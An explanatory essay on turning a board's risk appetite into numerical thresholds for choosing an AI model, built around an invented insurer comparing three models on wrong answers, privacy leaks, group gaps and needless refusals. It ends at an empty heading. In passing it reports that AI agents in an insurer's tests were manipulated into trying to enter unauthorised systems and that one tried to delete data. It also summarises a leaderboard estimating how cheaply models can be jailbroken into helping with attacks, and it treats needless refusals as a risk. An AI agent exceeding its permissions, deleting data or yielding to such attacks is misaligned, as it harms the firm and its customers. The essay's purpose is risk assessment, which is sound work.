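# Turning Risk Appetite Statements into Thresholds for Choosing AI Models

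## Choosing an AI model under a risk appetite: the terms and the setting

A risk appetite statement is a board's written account of how much risk, and what kinds, its organisation will accept in pursuit of its aims. Financial supervisors have pressed banks and insurers to write these statements since the 2008 financial crisis, and many organisations outside finance now have them. The wording tends to be broad. For example, a board may write that it has a low appetite for mistakes that cost customers money, and leave managers to work out how many mistakes "low" allows.

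Managers face that question in a new form when they buy artificial intelligence. Several developers sell large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. The models differ in how often they go wrong and in what way. For example, one gives fewer false answers, while another is harder to trick into revealing private data. Whoever chooses a model for a particular job must be able to show the board, an auditor or a supervisor that the choice keeps the organisation within the risk the board accepted. To do that, they need a selection threshold, the test score a model must meet to be eligible for the job.

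The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a bank buying a model may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own, because parts of the vendor's product may be proprietary. The Federal Reserve and the two other US banking agencies that issued the guidance say the bank should still learn what it can about the product's design, development data and performance, and keep checking that the product suits its purpose.

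### The vocabulary of risk appetite

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and the bodies that set international financial standards. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) set common definitions because the same terms meant different things in different countries and even within single firms. The principles mainly concern the largest institutions, but the FSB considers them relevant to insurers and other financial firms too.

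*Risk capacity*, in these definitions, is the most risk a firm can take on with its present resources before it breaches a constraint. Some constraints are capital and liquidity rules. Others are the firm's technical infrastructure, its staff's expertise and its duties towards customers, and with AI the firm may well reach these first. For example, a firm with nobody able to investigate a leak of customer data has little capacity for a tool that might cause one, however much capital it holds. *Risk appetite* is the total amount, and the kinds, of risk the firm is willing to take on within its capacity to reach its aims. *Risk limits* are quantitative measures that allocate the appetite to business lines, subsidiaries or categories of risk. The *risk profile* is the risk the firm carries at a given moment, before safeguards and, where appropriate, after them. Managers compare it with the appetite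 to see whether the firm is still within that appetite.

The board approves the statement, and the FSB makes the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer responsible for turning the board's expectations into targets and constraints for the business. These limits should be measurable and unambiguous, and a firm should not simply copy them from its peers or from the regulatory minimum. The statement should also contain measures of loss or negative outcomes that a firm can add up across its units and break down again. A firm can add thirty harmed customers in one department to twenty in another, but it cannot do the same with test scores for AI models, because an error rate of 2 per cent in each department does not make 4 per cent for the firm. This is a good reason to set the board's bounds on outcomes first and bring in test scores afterwards.

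The word "tolerance" is more troublesome. The FSB deliberately left it out in 2013, explaining in a footnote that authors give "risk appetite", "risk tolerance" and "risk limits" slightly different meanings and that, for simplicity, it would use only appetite and limits. It brought the word back in June 2026 in a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which defines risk tolerance as the boundaries of specific risks that a firm "can take or withstand". This definition conflates what a firm is able to bear (its capacity) with what it is willing to bear.

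The US federal government uses "tolerance" differently again, to mean the acceptable variance in performance around an objective. This fits its definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) cite from the federal budget office in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a report for the US standards institute NIST. If risk is about missing an objective, tolerance is the size of the miss that managers will accept. Suppose a claims office aims to pay within ten days but will accept twelve. Its tolerance is two days as a variance, or twelve days as a bound on the outcome. Both readings give the same figure where the objective is zero, as it often is for harm to customers. Where a firm plans for a certain number of errors, the figures differ, and two managers who use the word differently can agree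 on a number but mean different things by it.

For choosing an AI model, the more useful sense of *risk tolerance* is a measurable bound on a real outcome, which applies the appetite to one activity. An example is the maximum number of customers a year who may lose money because of a wrong answer. A risk limit is the share of the organisation's total tolerance allocated to one unit or use. Both apply to real events, so a test score can be used only after someone has worked out which score would keep those events within the bound.

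The FSB wants firms to assess both the *inherent risk* of each use of AI, which is the risk before any safeguards, and the *residual risk*, which remains once safeguards are in place. A model that often gives wrong answers carries a high inherent risk in customer service. If a trained employee reads every answer before it goes out, the residual risk may be modest, but the service will be slower and more expensive. A tolerance for customer losses applies to the residual risk, because only the errors that get past the safeguards affect customers.

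Outcomes also arrive late. A customer who gets a wrong answer about flood cover may find out only when a claim fails a year later. Firms therefore watch a *key risk indicator* (KRI), a measurable signal that stands in for a risk and triggers action at a set value. For example, a firm could track the weekly share of answers that reviewers have to correct, investigate when it reaches one level, and switch the assistant off at a higher one. An indicator is useful only to the extent that it tracks the harm. If customers start asking about a new product that reviewers don't know well enough to catch the model's errors, corrections will stay low while losses rise.

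### Model, system and use case

A risk assessment has to separate the model, the system and the use case, which people often lump together as "the AI". The *model* is the trained program that turns input text into output text. The *system* is everything the firm puts around the model: the standing instructions, the documents the model can search, the filters on inputs and outputs, the connections to customer records, and the staff who check the results. The *use case* is who uses the system, for what, how often, and what happens when it goes wrong. The same model can summarise internal meetings and tell customers whether their policy covers a burst pipe, but only a mistake in the second job could leave a customer paying for house repairs.

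The FSB rates the use case on both materiality and risk. Materiality is the importance of the use case to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal obligations. Risk covers the attributes that can harm the firm or its customers, including the AI's autonomy and its access to systems and sensitive data. The two ratings can differ. For example, an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, may do a trivial job but have access to a large store of personal data, so a fault in it could do serious damage.

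The board's risk appetite applies to use cases, and most safeguards belong to the system, but many of the test scores available to the person choosing a model describe only the model. A statement such as "model B is low risk" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use case, the safeguards, and the exposure, which is how many times a year people use the model in a way that could cause the harm in question.

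### What banks mean by "model risk"

Banks practiced model risk management long before chat assistants existed, and the name can be confusing. The Federal Reserve's guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a formula that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", which may follow from decisions people make based on the output. A sound and accurate model can still carry high model risk if a bank misapplies it.

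The risks of a language model overlap only partly with this. Its output is usually text, with no estimate to check against a later value. A customer may be harmed by acting on a false answer without the firm making any decision, and the harm may be a loss of privacy or unequal treatment that has no immediate financial consequence for the firm. Some terms also differ in meaning. "Inherent risk" in the US guidance reflects a model's complexity, assumptions and data quality, while the FSB uses it to mean the risk of a use case before safeguards. "Exposure" is the weight of the model's output in the bank's business decisions, not the number of times the model is used, and a bank might measure it by the size of a loan portfolio. A risk team that applies its old templates to a chat assistant can therefore complete every field but measure something other than the assistant's risks.

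### Who asks for the translation

In the United States, that same guidance does not cover chat assistants. The three agencies issued it on 17 April 2026 as SR 26-2, replacing SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on which banks had built their model risk management. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which acts through agents, on the ground that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI remain in scope. For anything outside the scope, the Federal Reserve refers banks to their own risk management and governance practices.

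The guidance is light even within its scope. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and they state that failure to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies also tell banks to consider the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency presents the guidance to the banks it supervises, adds that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of April 2026, the US agencies had not started gathering views on these systems, although many buyers were already choosing between them.

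The FSB comes closer to explicitly asking for the translation. Under Practice 1 of the 12 in its June consultation, the board and senior management align AI adoption with the firm's business model, risk appetite and strategy. They should consider AI risks when they set appetite and tolerance, and may name prohibited uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Appetite and tolerance then guide which uses of AI the firm selects and prioritizes, and how it monitors and reduces the risks. The FSB describes the result as a "coherent bridge between board-level oversight and management action".

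Under practice 6, firms should choose a model or system by weighing their business objectives and their operational and technical needs together with the materiality and risks of the use case. The factors include customer impact, intended use, data, staff expertise, legal requirements, costs and dependence on outside suppliers. The FSB acknowledges that these can conflict, since a high-performing model may be harder to explain and more expensive to run than a simpler one that would be adequate, but it gives no method for resolving such conflicts. Risk appetite is not among the factors of practice 6. It governs the selection of uses under practice 1, and the risks of the use then inform the selection of a model under practice 6, but the firm has to work out how to connect the two steps.

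The firm also has to record that step. Under practice 3, on risk management frameworks, the documentation of a use case can include the underlying model and why it was chosen. Some large international banks already keep a central inventory that lists the purpose, risk rating and approvals for each AI use, while some banks that have adopted less AI use spreadsheets.

The FSB took comments until 22 July 2026 and published the final report on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), an article on a technology news site, the final report kept the practices on risk appetite and on selection, and all 12 practices remain voluntary. The article also reports that a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data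 files.

The larger changes since June concern agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a new FSB recommendation that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped a guideline that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A trigger for human approval is itself a threshold, and here too the FSB leaves the firm to decide how much risk an agent may take alone.

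### An insurer and three models

The insurer, models and numbers in this example are invented. The insurer wants a chat assistant to answer customers' questions about their policies and claims, and expects 2,000,000 conversations a year. The assistant can look up customer records but cannot pay a claim or change a policy. The insurer has shortlisted three models and tested each on four *dimensions*, kinds of risk that testers score separately. Lower scores are better throughout.

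| Dimension | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (per cent) | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Privacy leaks under attack tests (per cent) | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Gap in correct answers between customer groups (percentage points) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Needless refusals (per cent) | 4 | 9 | 2 |

The score for wrong answers is the share of ordinary test questions that the model gets wrong. The privacy score is the share of attempts in which testers, acting as attackers, get the assistant to reveal another customer's data. The group gap measures how much better the model serves one group of customers than another. For example, if it answers 93 per cent of questions correctly for one group and 91 per cent for another, the gap is 2 points. A needless refusal occurs when the model declines to answer a legitimate question. This is a risk because a customer who gets no answer may miss the deadline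 for a claim.

Model C has the fewest wrong answers and the fewest refusals, but by far the most leaks. Model B is best on privacy and on the group gap, but refuses almost one in ten legitimate questions. Model A is best at nothing, but it leaks less than C and makes fewer errors and refusals than B. No model is at least as good as another on every dimension, so the table alone eliminates none of them. A board that has written only that it has a low appetite for harm to customers has not settled the choice either. A manager who thinks first of stolen data will read the statement as a case for B, while one who thinks first of customers without the cover they counted on will read it as a case for C. The insurer may also reject all three models and keep its telephone staff, who make mistakes too.

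One percentage point of 2,000,000 conversations is 20,000 conversations, so the 2.5-point difference between A and C on wrong answers would mean a difference of 50,000 wrong answers a year, if each conversation contains one question and customers ask the sort of questions the testers asked. The privacy score cannot be scaled up in the same way. Model A leaked data in 2 per cent of deliberate attacks, and the insurer does not know how many of its conversations will be attacked. Multiplying 2 per cent by 2,000,000 to forecast 40,000 leaks a year would assume an attack in every conversation.

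## From a risk appetite statement to a threshold on a test score

The insurer's board has written that it has a low appetite for mistakes that cost customers money, and its staff have test scores for three models. To connect the two, the insurer has to turn "low" into a numerical tolerance for losses, then work out the test score at which expected losses would reach it.

Many organisations go through these steps more quickly. Boultwood and Duncan (2025), in *ERM and Risk Appetite*, describe what they consider best practice in enterprise risk management (ERM), which covers all of an organisation's risks together. Senior leaders write a short qualitative statement for each major risk, and the organisation attaches a KRI to it. The organisation then sets upper and lower thresholds on the KRI, often based on trends in its own past data. When the KRI crosses a threshold, the manager responsible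 for the risk alerts senior leaders, who decide how to respond. In their hypothetical example, the board approves staff turnover of 2 to 5 per cent. After a breach in 2020, managers pay for a programme that brings turnover back into the range.

This works for staff turnover because the indicator is the outcome the board cares about. A test score is not such an outcome, because a wrong answer causes losses only when the model gives it to a customer, who may lose a great deal if the question is about a burst pipe. The insurer has also never run a chat assistant, so it has no past data. If it skipped the tolerance and set a threshold of 3 per cent wrong answers because that sounds low, nobody could tell whether the threshold was too strict or too lax.

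### What makes a tolerance measurable

Quinn and colleagues give five invented pairs of risk appetite and risk tolerance statements in their report for NIST. The examples concern cybersecurity, but the step from appetite to tolerance is the same for AI.

| Organisation | Appetite | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Global retailer | Minimise disruptions to customer-facing websites | Outages of up to 4 hours, for no more than 5 per cent of customers |
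| Government agency | Protect mission-critical systems from known vulnerabilities | Patch critical flaws in these systems within 14 days of discovery |
| Internet provider | Low appetite for missing the service levels in customer agreements | Apply patches by their deadlines, but test them well and keep availability at the agreed level |
| Academic institution | Some loss of students' computers is expected; no appetite for loss of sensitive data | Up to 10 per cent of laptops lost or stolen, only if the institution bans sensitive data from them |
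| Healthcare provider | Low appetite for exposures from weak access control or authentication | Multi-factor authentication on 100 per cent of critical healthcare applications |

The gain is clearest for the retailer, whose managers could argue about whether they had "minimised" disruptions but can check the server logs to see whether an outage lasted more than four hours and how many customers it affected. The tolerance is still incomplete because it doesn't specify a period. A website that went down for four hours every week would be down for 208 hours a year without any outage exceeding the limit. A complete tolerance specifies the event, how severe it must be to count, how many such events are acceptable, and over what period.

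The government agency's 14 days and the healthcare provider's 100 per cent are requirements on a safeguard, not limits on harm. Such requirements are practical because managers control them directly and can check them today. But an agency can patch every flaw on day 13 and still suffer a break-in on day two. Because it has not specified how many break-ins it would accept, it cannot work out whether 14 days is too long. The insurer's equivalent would be a rule that an employee reviews every answer about cover. That rule may be good, but it does not help anyone choose between models A, B and C, because the same reviewer could check all three models' answers.

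The internet provider's tolerance contains no figure. It refers to deadlines and service levels in other documents, so it is only as measurable as they are. It is still useful because it makes explicit that the provider faces two competing risks, since a late patch leaves the network open to attack and a hasty one can bring it down.

Quinn and colleagues say that a tolerance is always more specific than the appetite it applies and should stay within the boundaries that senior leaders set. Senior leaders need not set the tolerance themselves, and US federal policy generally leaves it to the programme or component, where people know the activity. At the insurer, the head of customer service could propose how many customers may lose money, and the board could check that this number fits what it meant by "low".

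### "Low" and "zero"

Two of the five appetite statements contain the words "low risk appetite", but they lead to different requirements. The internet provider has to keep the promises in its contracts, while the healthcare provider has to meet a requirement that allows no exceptions among critical applications. The word "low" cannot account for this difference. Someone in each organisation would also have had to decide how much was at stake and what was feasible.

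The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is a guide for public-sector teams that design, buy or run AI. An appendix sets out five levels of appetite (averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager) for each of nine categories of risk, including fairness, security and financial loss. The levels differ mainly in their adjectives. On legal risk, an averse department has "zero appetite" for any project that might face a legal challenge, even one that is highly unlikely to succeed. A cautious department accepts "little chance" of a successful challenge. An eager one accepts a high chance of losing if the benefits could be exceptional. On fairness, the minimal level allows a "low chance" of any repercussion for people's rights, and the cautious level allows a "little chance" of a significant impact.

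None of the 45 definitions contains a figure other than the word "zero", and in one category the levels appear to be out of order. On harm to people's physical and mental well-being, an averse department has zero appetite for projects with a *high* chance of repercussions, while a minimal one accepts only essential projects with a low chance. Taken literally, these definitions would let an averse department take on a project with a moderate chance of harm that a minimal department would have to refuse. This is presumably a drafting error, and someone would probably have noticed it if the table had contained figures.

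The UK government tells departments to adapt and replace the examples in the table. It warns that teams without "clearly defined and measurable levels" of appetite will run into obstacles, and calls defining the appetite the most challenging part of any such toolkit. Its method for scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 does not match the scores to the levels of appetite. Similarly, in its 2026 handbook for executives, the MindForge consortium asks financial firms in Singapore to integrate AI-specific risks into their risk appetite, but leaves the detailed guidance on how to do so to a later handbook, according to the law firm Linklaters.

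Phrases such as "little chance" can refer to a single conversation or to a whole year, and the difference is especially important for a system that people use very often. Suppose a manager at the insurer takes "little chance" to mean one in a million for each conversation. With 2,000,000 conversations a year, the insurer should expect two such events a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. A colleague who applies "little chance" to the whole year would reject the same assistant.

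"Zero appetite" already contains a number, but applying it literally to losses from wrong answers would stop the insurer from answering customers' questions at all, because all three of its models and its telephone staff give some wrong answers. A board sometimes does want a ban. Boultwood and Duncan give the example of a large financial institution with zero tolerance for the death of a worker, which makes sense because nothing in its work requires anyone to risk their life. A mining company could adopt the same words, but it would have to change how it operates to keep to them.

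A board can also get close to zero by removing the exposure. The academic institution in the NIST example has no appetite for losing sensitive data, yet accepts the loss of one laptop in ten. It can accept this because it prohibits sensitive data on those laptops, so a stolen laptop exposes no sensitive data as long as students follow the rule. The insurer could similarly give its assistant no access to customer records. But it wants the assistant to discuss individual claims, so it has accepted some chance of a leak.

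Some boards that write "zero" may instead mean that they will treat every case as unacceptable when it happens, investigate it and compensate the customer. This is a sensible policy for dealing with incidents, but it doesn't help in choosing a model when every model on the shortlist could cause an incident. Whoever turns the statement into a threshold has to ask the board which meaning it intended.

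### Linking a model's score to its safeguards

Once the tolerance is a number, the score a model needs depends on how many of its errors the insurer's safeguards catch. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain how the tolerance, the score and the safeguards are related. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They wrote for developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and address much larger harms than a rejected insurance claim, but the same structure applies to an insurer.

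A developer begins with a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues prefer to express this as a probability and a severity over a period, such as a chance of less than 1 per cent a year of causing $500 million in economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario in words and quantify only its probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

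The developer then turns the tolerance into thresholds on two kinds of measurable signal. One is the KRI, which for a frontier developer is usually the model's score on a test of some dangerous ability. The other is a *key control indicator* (KCI), which shows how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attempts in which attackers get round the model's refusals. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold that the safeguards must reach if the model reaches the KRI threshold. The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so "setting any two parameters determines the third".

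Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rule. If a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, its developer must maintain level 3 security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. A developer with weaker security would have to keep the model's score lower or accept a higher risk. If the developer cannot reach the required KCI threshold, which is level 3 security in this example, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development.

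The rule needs a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how the AI's abilities lead to harm, with a probability or a size for each step. Campos and colleagues suggest getting these numbers from experts where measurements are lacking. For example, a developer could survey specialists on which tasks a language model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large US company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then make up the benchmark, so scores on it would be tied to real-world risk from the start. In a footnote, they concede that establishing such quantitative links is still challenging. Fixing two quantities determines the third only if the rest of the risk model is known, so if the experts' estimates about the malware are wrong, the KCI threshold will be wrong too, even if the developer calculates it carefully.

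Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so frontier developers often have to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's abilities. The insurer, as a buyer, has more options. It can choose another model, add human reviewers, or narrow the range of questions that the assistant answers.

In aviation, the US regulator sets the tolerance at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set tolerances for frontier AI too, through a democratically legitimate process, because the risks fall on society. Until then, they want developers to set and document their own. For an insurer's chat assistant, the insurer's board is a more natural choice to set the tolerance, although the customers, who would lose the money, have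 no say there either.

### The tolerances that AI developers publish

It would be convenient for buyers to adopt the model developer's own risk tolerance. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from the work of Campos and colleagues. On each criterion, 0 per cent means the framework does not mention the matter, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

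Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Meta came first with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost all the others were below 10. The developers did better at describing the harms they want to prevent. Meta scored 75 per cent on that criterion for listing the catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk, and xAI scored 50 per cent for specifying more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But no developer expresses its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. A threshold of a hundred deaths without a probability is like a rule at the insurer that customers must not lose more than £500, which doesn't specify how many customers may lose more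 or how often.

The other links are weak too. According to Stelling and colleagues, no developer documents how it arrives at its tolerances. They gave no developer more than 10 per cent for setting measurable thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round the model's refusals succeed. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 per cent, for showing that the paired thresholds keep the remaining risk below the tolerance, and half of the developers scored 10 per cent or less.

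Stelling and colleagues scored the documents at face value, so a developer with careful private practices and a short document would score badly. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. They all work or worked at SaferAI, two of them were main authors of the framework behind the criteria, and SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its document, one of the twelve. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. I would not read much into the difference between 16 and 13 per cent. The finding that no document states a probability is firmer, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

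Even a complete set of tolerances would be of little direct use to the insurer, because the frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A model could meet every tolerance and still be wrong about flood cover, so the insurer has to build its own chain from its risk appetite statement to a threshold on a test score.

### Deriving the insurer's threshold

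Suppose the board agrees that at most 20 customers a year may lose more than £500 through a wrong answer from the assistant. This tolerance specifies the event, the size of loss that counts, the maximum number of customers and the period, including any of these that the retailer's tolerance lacked or left vague.

The next step is to estimate how often a wrong answer from the model causes a loss. Most of the 2,000,000 conversations cannot cause one, because the customer only wants to change an address or find a form. The insurer assumes an exposure of 100,000 conversations a year, in which the customer asks about coverage and the answer may determine what they do about a repair or a claim. It also assumes that its safeguards miss 10 per cent of the wrong answers, and that 4 per cent of those missed cost a customer more than £500, since many customers will not act on the answer, will ask someone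 else, or will lose less. The 4 per cent is by far the least certain of these numbers, because the insurer has no record of such losses to base it on.

Multiplying the steps gives:

expected losses a year = exposure × wrong-answer rate × share of errors missed × share of missed errors that cause a loss

= 100,000 × wrong-answer rate × 0.10 × 0.04

= 400 × wrong-answer rate

To keep expected losses at 20 or fewer, the selection threshold is a wrong-answer rate of at most 20 ÷ 400, or 5 per cent. Model A, for example, gets 4 per cent of questions wrong, which means 4,000 wrong answers to coverage questions. The safeguards catch 3,600 of them, the other 400 reach customers, and 16 customers lose more than £500.

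In Campos and colleagues' terms, the wrong-answer rate is the KRI and the share of errors the safeguards miss is the KCI. If the safeguards miss 20 per cent of errors instead of 10, expected losses rise to 800 times the wrong-answer rate, and the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent. The table shows how the choice of model changes with the quality of the safeguards.

| Errors missed by safeguards (per cent) | Threshold on wrong answers (per cent) | Expected losses, model A | Expected losses, model B | Expected losses, model C |
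|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 16 | 18 | 6 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 64 | 72 | 24 |

With safeguards that miss 10 per cent of errors, all three models are eligible on this dimension. At 20 per cent only C is, and at 40 per cent none of them is. A manager who has already chosen a model can use the same calculation to find out how good the safeguards must be. To keep losses within the tolerance, they can miss at most a third of model C's errors, 12.5 per cent of model A's or about 11 per cent of model B's. B is therefore a riskier choice than its eligibility at 10 per cent suggests. If tired reviewers let 12 per cent of errors through instead of 10, its expected losses rise to between 21 and 22, which is over the limit.

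The board must also decide whether "at most 20" limits the average number of losses per year or the number in any single year. The calculation keeps the *expected* number at 20, which is an average over many years, so the actual number will be higher in some years and lower in others. If losses occur independently of one another, a model with exactly 20 expected losses will cause more than 20 in about 44 per cent of years. A board that wanted no more than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 20 in any year would have to reduce expected losses to about 14. The threshold would then be about 3.5 per cent, and both A and B would fail. Losses from a language model may also cluster, because a model that gets a flood clause wrong may get it wrong for every customer who asks about it, and this makes bad years worse. The insurer in the example applies its tolerance to expected losses, so its threshold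 stays at 5 per cent, but the board should know that it has made this choice.

The derivation also assumes that the safeguards catch the same share of errors from every model. This may well be false, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may make subtler ones, which reviewers find harder to spot. If the safeguards miss 10 per cent of A's errors but 35 per cent of C's, the expected number of losses is 21 for C and only 16 for A, even though C's test score is much better. It would be worth having the reviewers check a sample of answers from each model before relying on a single figure for all three.

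Despite these doubts, a calculated threshold is still better than one chosen because it sounds low. A manager who thinks 5 per cent is too strict and a colleague who thinks it is too lax must each identify which number in the calculation is wrong. They may find that they agree about the tolerance and disagree only about how good the reviewers are, which the insurer can measure.

### Whether anyone can fix an acceptable risk in advance

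The chain starts with a board deciding how many losses it can accept, and some scholars think this is the wrong place to start. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that people choose between courses of action, which have benefits as well as risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver may take the extra risk of passing a slow car to save time, but put off a trip home until well after the bars close if waiting is little trouble. Neither choice reveals a level of risk the driver finds acceptable in general. Fischhoff concludes that people lose sight of the context so easily that they might do best to avoid the term "acceptable level of risk". He also cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which surveyed the health risks society faces and the standards of various institutions, and found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases.

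If the insurer's telephone staff already cause more than 25 such losses a year, a tolerance of 20 would exclude an assistant that causes 25, even though it would be an improvement. But even 20 losses are hard to justify if the assistant brings customers no benefit. The insurer can't judge whether 20 is the right tolerance until it has considered what the assistant offers and what it would do without the assistant.

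Fischhoff also proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, and he rejects cost-benefit analysis in which large gains for some people cancel out the losses of others. By this standard, the insurer cannot defend 20 losses by pointing to the many customers who got a quick answer, because the 20 customers who lost money are worse off. But it could pay those 20 as if the assistant had been right, which would move the loss to the insurer, who chose the model.

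Others object to the notion of appetite itself. Power (2009) argues in *The risk management of nothing* that an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He wants boards and regulators to understand appetite as the result of a continuing process within the organisation, in which values count as much as metrics, and he criticises enterprise risk management for following "the logic of the audit trail". The insurer's calculation could easily have the same flaw. An auditor could confirm each step from the stated tolerance through the formula to the threshold, even if the 4 per cent in the middle were a guess that nobody had questioned.

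Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2019), in *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of ‘Risk Appetite’*, object to the metaphor because an appetite is for something rewarding, and firms want the reward, never the risk. Someone who takes the metaphor literally may come to see more risk as desirable in itself. If two options offer the same reward, a sensible manager takes the safer one, unless confused by an instruction to have a higher risk appetite. Anyone who treats a tolerance as a budget to spend, an image that Campos and colleagues use, could make this mistake. Model C would leave 14 of the insurer's 20 tolerable losses unused on this dimension, but that is no reason to prefer Model B, which would use 18. Marshall and colleagues still regard risk appetite as a valuable tool that needs further development.

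The best defence of a fixed tolerance is that it lets a board delegate. A board cannot weigh the benefits and risks of every model for every use, so it sets a bound and lets managers decide within it. Fischhoff himself explains that people find this attractive because it gives designers a clear target and lets technical staff check compliance without making a new political or ethical decision in each case. His argument is strongest against a single level for all technologies, and much weaker against a tolerance for one activity, provided the board considered the benefits and the alternatives when it set the number. His objection still holds if the board took the 20 from another product or chose it because it was a round number.

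A tolerance can also change. Quinn and colleagues say that when a risk exceeds the tolerance and no safeguard or insurance can bring it back within it, the people who run the system should go to the managers above them. Together they may adjust the tolerance, demand stronger security or make another decision based on the risk. If they cannot treat an unacceptable risk at a reasonable cost, they must avoid it, which may mean redesigning the service. Managers can also loosen a tolerance where results have been good, or tighten it when the combined risk of several systems is too high. Risk appetite used this way is fairly close to the continuing process that Power asks for.

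But a tolerance is useless if an organisation relaxes it whenever it is inconvenient. Boultwood and Duncan write that when an organisation cannot treat a risk, or decides that it can live with it for a time, senior leaders must accept the risk and increase their current appetite. If they do this every time a popular model fails, the threshold only records decisions managers have already made. An organisation can guard against this by limiting who may change the threshold and requiring them to explain any change. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit tolerance makes any weakening visible. When they compared successive safety frameworks, they found that xAI and Google DeepMind had made some of their commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but published its reasons at length, so outsiders could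 at least dispute them.

If the insurer chose model A and then discovered that its safeguards miss 20 per cent of errors, it would expect 32 customers a year to lose more than £500, above its tolerance of 20. The manager in charge could improve the review until it missed no more than 12.5 per cent of errors, switch to model C and accept its worse record on privacy leaks, or ask the board to raise the tolerance to 32. The board would then have to decide whether the assistant's benefits to customers justify 12 more of them a year losing more than £500, and whether the insurer should pay those customers back.

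## What model risk scores measure

The insurer could set a threshold of 5 per cent wrong answers because it had run the tests itself and knew what it was counting. Many buyers have to start from scores that someone else has published. These may be percentages, grades, ranks or marks out of five, and scores with similar names can measure different things. Before comparing a score with a tolerance, a buyer has to find out what the testers counted and whether they reported the count itself or only how it compares with another model's.

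### How testers produce scores

The simplest score is a *failure rate*. Testers send the model a fixed list of prompts (messages a user might type), and a person or program judges whether each answer is acceptable. The score is the share of answers judged unacceptable. The insurer's score for wrong answers is a failure rate. It depends on the questions as well as the model, so all three models might have done worse if the insurer had asked only about flood clauses.

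An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which testers get the model to break a rule, as in the insurer's privacy test. The rate depends heavily on the attackers' skill and persistence, so some testers measure the attacker's effort instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

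*Group disparity measures* compare a model's behaviour towards different groups of people. The insurer's group gap is one example. Other testers look for stereotypes. For example, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five sets of safety tests, including one for discrimination, BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions about people. A model could do well on BBQ and still give worse answers to customers who write in a dialect.

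*Expert ratings* are scores, often from 1 to 5, that experts give after reading test results and the vendor's documents. The UK government's toolkit uses them for likelihood and impact. Experts can consider things that no test covers, such as how quickly a vendor fixes faults, but two experts may mean different things by a score of 3.

Testers also derive other scores from these. A *relative grade* compares a model's failure rate with a reference model's, and a "trust" or "safety" score combines several results into one number.

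### AILuminate, from prompt to grade

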